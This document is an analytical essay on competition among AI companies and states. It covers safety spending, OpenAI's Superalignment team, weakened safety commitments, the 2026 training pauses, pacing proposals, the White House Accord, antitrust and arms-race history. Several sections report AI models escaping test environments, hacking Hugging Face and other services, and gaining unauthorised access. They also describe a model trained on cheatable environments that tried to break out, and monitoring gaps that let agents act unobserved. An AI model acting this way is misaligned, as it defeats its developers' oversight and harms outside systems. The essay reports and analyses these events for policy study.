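Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercises both suggest that states become more aggressive when they expect the winner of a race to dominate, and that governments would struggle to check what rivals and companies claim about their AI. Players in both reach these conclusions under very different rules, which makes it less likely that one set of rules produced them. Governments also react late in both, but this is weaker evidence because both designs assume it. Intelligence Rising lets companies move faster than governments, and RAND's scenarios start after a crisis has begun.

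Organisers can test whether a feature of a scenario affects players' decisions by varying it at random. The Washington think tank CSIS did this in early 2023 in a series of games about a great-power crisis. The players, who had at least ten years of national security experience, received different information about how far the rival had integrated AI into its national security work. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI integration had no observable effect on their strategy.

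This seems to conflict with the other exercises, but a rival whose forces already use AI is less frightening than one about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The players may have treated AI as just another military technology that offered too small an advantage to change their plans.

CSIS has also tried to make the rival more realistic. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of two US House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. This avoids relying on Western players to guess what China would do, but past hacking may be a poor guide to how China would act if it feared losing a race to superintelligence. Pham and colleagues' experiments also give reason for caution, because a few words about attitude to risk greatly changed how recklessly language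 models played.

A randomised version of Two Moonshots could test whether expecting dominance makes players more aggressive. Half the groups would read an intelligence assessment that the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead for years, and the other half would read that rivals will catch up within months. If the first half recommended sabotage much more often, the difference would be hard to attribute to players' existing attitudes.

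## What companies spend on safety while they compete

In the Intelligence Rising games, players who ran companies put most of their research into capability. Real companies publish little about how they divide their research, so outsiders have to rely on partial figures, mostly from the companies themselves.

### What the available figures measure

The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At least two-thirds of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went on training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the 6% held for all of that work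 over the six months, safety would have used about 4% of Anthropic's total computing power, worth roughly $360 million. Gan's model of racing laboratories assumes 5%.

The estimate covers only one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pace, which suggests that competition affects those numbers, but it doesn't say by how much.

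Spending figures are harder to find. The main costs in Anthropic's prospectus are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, so safety spending is combined with other costs.

Staff numbers are also incomplete. OpenAI's best-known safety team had about 25 people when the company closed it in 2024. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had moved earlier. Neither number shows what share of the company's workforce works on safety. Some of the Anthropic staff are also working on security, which protects the company's trade secrets as well as the public.

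*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, or less than one per company per month. The count leaves out unpublished work, and without the companies' total output it can't show what share of research goes to safety. It is more useful for showing gaps. Delaney and Guest found that three areas, including the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, had few or no papers and weak commercial incentives.

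Outside assessments judge the results of safety work, or what companies disclose about it, rather than its cost. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Its graders relied on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company that does good work in secret would score badly. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, the testing organisation, has questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

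Companies can also set goals and report whether they meet them. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that was at least as good at breaking its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. This is better evidence of the quality of the work than a share of computing power, but Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result.

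There is no measure of safety spending that every leading company defines the same way and reports every year, so nobody can check whether safety's share of spending falls when rivals get closer, as most of the race models predict. The evidence that competition reduces safety effort therefore comes mainly from individual cases.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling superintelligence. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but closed it less than a year later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people who knew the team's work all said it never got close to 20%. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the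 oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that was 100 units a year, the team was due 5 of them, and OpenAI's capacity then tripled, those 5 units would be only 1.7% of the total. So 1% to 2% of current capacity could be closer to the promise than it looks. But Kahn's sources said the team's share was far too small even when measured against the July 2023 amount, and OpenAI closed the team, so it could not make up the difference later.

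Tan cites the resignations that followed as evidence that laboratories give up safety for speed. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, supported that view when he left, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

There are at least two other explanations for the shortage of chips, and the first is office politics. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse, and the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, the dispute could have worsened the shortage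 but not started it.

The second is that OpenAI's leaders may have expected little from this kind of research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by stressing rigorous testing of models in development over theories about controlling future ones. In a later interview with the New Yorker, Altman said his outlook did not match much of the traditional thinking on AI safety, according to Tech Brew. Someone with that view might have given the team fewer chips even if OpenAI had no rivals.

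Leike's complaint about products doesn't prove that competition was the cause either, because a monopolist with too few chips would also have to choose between its customers and its safety researchers. OpenAI's quarterly allocations would be better evidence, because they would show whether the chips went to work meant to match rivals and whether other long-term research lost out as much. A public promise didn't protect the safety budget in this case. Competition may well have contributed, but it is only one of several likely causes.

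### Shorter testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The Financial Times based its report on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing had fewer resources and was less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

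OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. According to The Decoder, when a reporter asked about the cuts again, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework, which combines automated tests with in-depth reviews.

Automation could have made tests shorter without making them less careful, at least for known faults. A program can send a model thousands of dangerous requests overnight. Automation helps less with finding faults that nobody has thought to look for, or with catching a model that behaves well because it can tell it is being tested. People need time to find these problems, and the testers complained that they had too little.

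The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, because companies now release models more often and in smaller steps. In six weeks of autumn 2026, the four leading American companies released twelve models, or about one per company every two weeks. At that pace, a company that tested each model for six months would have about 13 in testing at once. But rivalry is probably one reason for the pace, so competition could have shortened the tests even if nobody at OpenAI decided to care less about safety.

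The link to competition is more direct here than in the Superalignment case because it involves release dates, but it is still an inference. The testers knew their deadlines had shrunk, but they may not have known why. An example of OpenAI moving a launch forward to beat a rival, and cutting tests to meet the new date, would be much stronger evidence.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

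Companies also account for competition in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and guards against dangerous capabilities. When it announced the April 2025 version, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

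This argument makes some sense when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing them. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each unsafe system adds another chance of disaster, as in the Intelligence Rising games.

Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. One problem is that OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. Another is that if every company had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

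Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The new version drops that language and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

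Anthropic's old pledge was less absolute than many people thought, because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind, whereas it used to start from strong ones and could relax them if rivals were careless.

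The July revision describes three such situations. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or one that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
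| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match their precautions or do better, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise in the first row fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader with a big enough advantage can be safe without losing the race. It may rarely apply, because Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. The second row describes the kind of conditional restraint that could resolve a trust dilemma, but it requires evidence about every competitor, so one secretive company can stop it from applying. If Anthropic had an 80% chance of getting good evidence about each of four rivals, and these chances were independent,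 it would have only a 41% chance of getting good evidence about all four.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy, and the objections

Anthropic's main argument is that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

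In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition for changing its policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. For example, stopping the best-equipped state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

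Williams and Freund also worry that weakening its promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown governments that the danger was serious. If Anthropic instead publishes a report that admits to high risk but defends the release, probably neither will happen. Other companies could also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, which outsiders could have checked.

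On balance they came to see the new policy more favourably, because they never thought a pause was likely and they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. Anthropic didn't weaken any of its existing safeguards. It agreed to publish regular Risk Reports on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, although it still largely assesses itself.

This is the clearest evidence that competition affects safety policy, because Anthropic cites its rivals as a reason. But it concerns what Anthropic promises to do, not how much it spends now. Companies also don't always act on the conditions they state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model on its own.

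### When competition raises safety effort

Companies also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic credits its own example for this, and notes that some companies have also built filters like its own against biological weapons. But governments were pushing for such frameworks too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, so some of the later ones probably resulted more from that promise than from rivalry.

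Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice now build on these frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. By voluntarily imitating each other, companies have helped to create something closer to a common rule, at least for publishing safety plans, though imitation can spread weaker promises just as easily.

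Safety measures don't seem to hurt sales much, at least for now. Mowshowitz accepts that several of Anthropic's choices came at substantial cost, including its aggressive filtering of biology requests and its delay in releasing Mythos. Yet its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later. Anthropic might have grown even faster without those measures, so this doesn't show that customers will pay for safety. It also had more demand than its chips could serve, so turning away one customer often left room for another. Safety measures could reduce sales more once chips are plentiful.

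Reputation gives companies a reason to do safety research, but mainly research that outsiders notice. Delaney and Guest therefore considered reputation, along with regulation and usefulness to a company's products, when they assessed which kinds of research companies had reasons to pursue. The argument that legal liability gives companies a reason to invest in safety is still mostly theoretical. Nobody could collect damages after a global catastrophe, but Tan argues that the threat of paying for smaller disasters can still deter companies from risking one, because both come from the same failures of control. The deterrent would be weak if the failures that lead to global catastrophe didn't cause smaller disasters first.

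### What AI researchers think

In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, Katja Grace and colleagues found that about 70% thought society should give safety research more priority than it did, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. The question was about society as a whole, so the answers don't show whether researchers blame companies, or competition, for the shortfall. Researchers who worry about safety may also have been more willing to answer, and the survey predates both the reported cuts in testing and the change in Anthropic's policy.

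## Pauses and pledges by AI companies in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their work for safety reasons, but none stopped developing AI altogether. The main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

| Company | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks used in RL | About a month from April |
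| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks after a July incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks after the July incidents |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |

### Anthropic's freeze in April

The first pause came in April, before the year's best-known incidents, when Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks on which its models train. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded cheating. In some runs, Anthropic had also accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach the model to hide its thinking. Anthropic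 found problems in more than 10% of its environments and fixed them before using those environments again.

That month Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these moves alongside the company's response to the July incidents. But Anthropic says the effort began in early April and most teams had finished by early summer, so public pressure over the incidents can't explain it. Anthropic was worried that well-equipped attackers would target its new Mythos model, and that its defences were falling behind its own use of AI agents.

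Much of the disruption was to products, though some researchers moved from model training to work on safeguards. Anthropic does not estimate how much this delayed its models.

### What OpenAI stopped after July

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August it said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing the development of one of its own models over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

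Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the July incident, it had stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued after that under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

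OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. It also doesn't say when the largest run was due to start, so outsiders can't calculate how late it was.

The new monitoring may eventually set research back more than the pause. Automated systems now check what models do during training and tests, and OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power for research and uses a fifth of it to run monitored models, the monitoring reduces its research each year by as much as stopping everything for two weeks.

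In Gan's baseline model, a two-week pause by every laboratory at the start of the takeoff period would cut the risk of disaster only from 75% to about 74% if nothing else changed. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from what a company fixes during the pause. OpenAI used its pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, but in September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error.

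### Whether Anthropic slowed down too

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the two companies but noted that neither was stopping.

Anthropic had also paused some work. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in an outside organisation's test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. By 31 August the tests were running again and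 most RL had resumed, though some environments still needed a manual review.

The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but neither company seems to have slowed down because the other did. Each was responding to its own failures, and each announced its pause in training only after most of the work had resumed. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond in kind to a rival's pause, but a laboratory that announces its pause weeks later gives its rivals no chance to do so.

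However, information about the accident did spread. Anthropic might not have found its own incidents so soon if OpenAI had kept quiet. Rivals may therefore find it easier to make each other more careful by sharing accident reports than by matching each other's speed.

Anthropic's pause in training is better evidence of its willingness to slow down than its pause in testing, since safety tests don't make models more capable. Anthropic used the training pause to build a monitor that detects attempts to escape from the training environments. A separate experiment supports its view that flawed environments are dangerous. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models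 misbehaved to the same degree.

### Fear, security failures or public pressure?

Security failures best explain the summer pauses, because the companies stopped much the same kinds of work that had gone wrong. OpenAI first paused work with models that could run code or reach the internet, and Anthropic first paused cybersecurity tests and risky training environments. OpenAI's safety framework also required stronger safeguards for a model as capable as Astra.

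Fear of more serious incidents probably played a part too. OpenAI held back its largest run while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended, which goes beyond repairing a security hole. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader change in how laboratories thought about building larger systems safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which was reason to worry about what else they had missed.

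The evidence for outside pressure is weaker. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Pressure from staff and investors could explain why the companies publicized their pauses, but the security failures better explain what they chose to stop. These motives are hard to separate, because a company about to sell shares also has a commercial reason to avoid an accident.

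### From September to November

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after the September incident. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

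A day earlier, the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. AI agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders therefore still depend partly on OpenAI's word that it was safe to resume.

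Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of how the model itself behaved. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited only two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new model. OpenAI's rivals did not wait, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

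Meta's delay is harder to assess. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and an example of a company holding back by itself helped his case. His remark doesn't show how much time Meta lost, or whether the model would otherwise have been ready.

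In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause in testing, because it directly affects a more capable model. But like the other pauses, it was one company's decision and did not limit other companies.

### The call to pace the frontier

Alaga and Schuett had already proposed, in *Coordinated pausing*, that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate pauses when they find any. When OpenAI found that Astra might be dangerous, no such arrangement bound its rivals.

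The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, but it did not ask for a pause. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees also signed, but signing did not commit a company to any particular speed.

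Dario Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown that large groups of agents could work together on attacks nobody had asked for. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

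His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives an outside team the same kind of access as its employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments and reports incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
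- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who do not limit how fast it develops AI. The evaluators could still make later limits easier to verify. Amodei also says that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress.

Sam Altman agreed that pacing is needed and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" but proposed no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan.

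By November Anthropic had started to keep its promise to work with embedded evaluators, but the joint limit on speed was still a proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace development more generally. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but he still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

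### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics of pacing warn that government limits could mainly protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom. But Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell its shares. Amodei's first essay gives critics some support, since it says coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

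Whether pacing favours the leader depends on the rule. Suppose a leader has 10 units of capability, a follower has 8, and each can gain one unit a year. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the gap stays at 2 units, but the follower needs four years instead of two to reach the leader's current level. If the rule sets a ceiling at 10 units and raises it by half a unit a year, only the leader has to slow down, and the follower catches up in four years. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy works like the ceiling, because a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up.

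A ceiling would address the complaint that pacing locks in the leader's position, but not Karpf's concern about who chooses the ceiling, because a leading company could still lobby for one that suited its own products. New companies might also struggle to pay for evaluators and audits that a large company can easily afford.

Some critics doubt that a company can lead the race and also slow it down. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says a leading company has more influence, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this encourages Anthropic's rivals to race to superintelligence too, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. The strategy reduces risk only if the better safety practices Anthropic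 spreads matter more than the speed it adds.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* sets out its terms. Each company is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity
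2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of its board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not require companies to publish what their auditors find, and it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Its text leaves open making the four measures law later. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had already rejected a slowdown. This may help explain why the Accord covers only safety controls.

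Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company could still set its own speed and would gain as much as before from finishing early. Audits could lower the risk by leading to more or better safety work, but companies would also race faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. Even if a law made the four measures compulsory, each company could still choose its own speed.

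This follows from the model's assumptions, but there are three reasons it might not hold in practice. First, the model leaves out the delays that auditors can cause. OpenAI paused training when it found security failures, and an auditor who found similar failures might persuade another company to do the same. If audits delayed every company equally, they would act like a weak common rule, because no company would fall behind its rivals. But the Accord gives auditors no power to impose such a delay.

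Second, the laboratories in Gan's model can't promise to slow down for as long as their rivals do, because each sets its speed only once. Real companies can make that promise, and auditors could help them check that everyone was keeping it, but only if companies let rivals see enough of the audit results.

The third problem is that serving customers adds nothing to the payoff Gan's laboratories maximise, so they lose nothing by abandoning customers to race faster. Real companies need revenue to pay for chips, so they probably couldn't speed up as much to offset their safety spending.

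These objections make it plausible that audits would slow companies a little, but they don't show that the Accord has done so. The twelve models that the leading American companies released in October and November don't settle the question either, because the companies had probably begun work on many of them before signing the Accord.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei says some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and antitrust law is a major reason. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay better models by a year, customers would wait longer and neither company would have to fear being overtaken by the other. A cartel that limits production harms customers in a similar way.

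A good motive does not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that the National Society of Professional Engineers could not forbid its members to compete on price, rejecting the society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without further inquiry. They judge others by whether they harm competition more than they help it, a test called the "rule of reason". Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that applies this more lenient test to qualifying research ventures and to the development of standards. Competitors therefore face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test a model than in agreeing on when to release it. Gan also cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the regular meetings under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

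Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. In his model, a common rule moves computing power from research to customers, who get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. The model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. Gan also doesn't claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless, since companies could use safety talks to limit competition in other ways.

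A company that slows down on its own makes no agreement with its rivals, but in Gan's model this achieves much less than a common rule. A legal limit would bind every company without a private deal between them. Companies could also watch each other and slow down only while their rivals did, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. They would need to know how fast their rivals were moving, but competitors who exchange private plans can attract antitrust scrutiny even without a formal agreement. An independent evaluator could reduce that problem by reporting only whether each company had kept to its self-imposed limit.

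## How states have acted, in earlier weapons races and in the AI rivalry

No court can make the United States and China slow down, although American courts can bind American companies. Earlier weapons races show how governments have behaved without a court to restrain them. Political scientists have counted how often such races ended in war and how often one state tried to destroy another's nuclear programme.

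### Arms races and war

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 disputes between states. To identify arms races, Wallace multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, so that a high figure would mean both were arming fast. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

Other researchers soon challenged this result. A political scientist's teaching post, *simple tests for arms races war* (2025), compares Wallace's figures with those from Paul Diehl (1983) and Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), and adds a new count. The table shows how many disputes became wars.

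| Count | After an arms race | Without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| New count, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Critics could not reproduce Wallace's measure and suspected that it also picked up countries arming alone. Wallace also counted each pair of enemies separately, so most of the wars came from the two world wars. Diehl corrected for these problems and found a difference small enough to be due to chance. But Diehl had only 13 arms races, so the true rate of war after one could have been from about 5% to 54%, a range that includes Sample's 26%.

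Sample found a link whichever measure of arms races or set of disputes she used, and excluding the contested world-war pairs made little difference. Many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years. The 2025 count is consistent with Sample's findings, though its author warns that the measure of military build-ups is unfinished. The count also records pairs of states, so one large war can appear many times.

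Disputes that follow an arms race therefore seem about three times as likely to become wars as those that don't. But roughly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars in Sample's count had no arms race before them.

It is much harder to show that arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, ask whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. An arms race might cause war by deepening mistrust and strengthening hawks at home. But countries that already expect to fight, perhaps over territory, have a reason to arm.

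A made-up example shows how misleading the link between arms races and war could be. Suppose that 100 disputes are between bitter rivals and 400 are between milder ones. Bitter rivals go to war 30% of the time and milder ones 5%, whether or not they arm. If 60 of the disputes between bitter rivals and 20 of those between milder ones follow an arms race, war breaks out in 24% of the disputes that follow an arms race and 7% of the others. That is close to Sample's result, even though arming has no effect in this example.

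The counts could also miss cases in which arming keeps the peace, because they include only disputes that occurred, not those that a build-up deterred.

### How often states attack nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to a preventive attack on an AI project. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. That count predates the Israeli and US bombing of nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025.

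Many of the attacks took place during existing wars. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Only a handful took place outside such wars, including Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

Fuhrmann also describes at least nine cases in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, but India called off the raid at the last minute. The Soviet Union considered attacking South Africa's nuclear programme in the 1970s and asked the United States for help, without success.

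Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for what these cases had in common, using every attack or serious plan that they could identify between 1941 and 2000. Three things made a state more likely to attack or consider it:

- a history of violent conflict with the target
- a highly autocratic government in the target country
- different foreign policy interests

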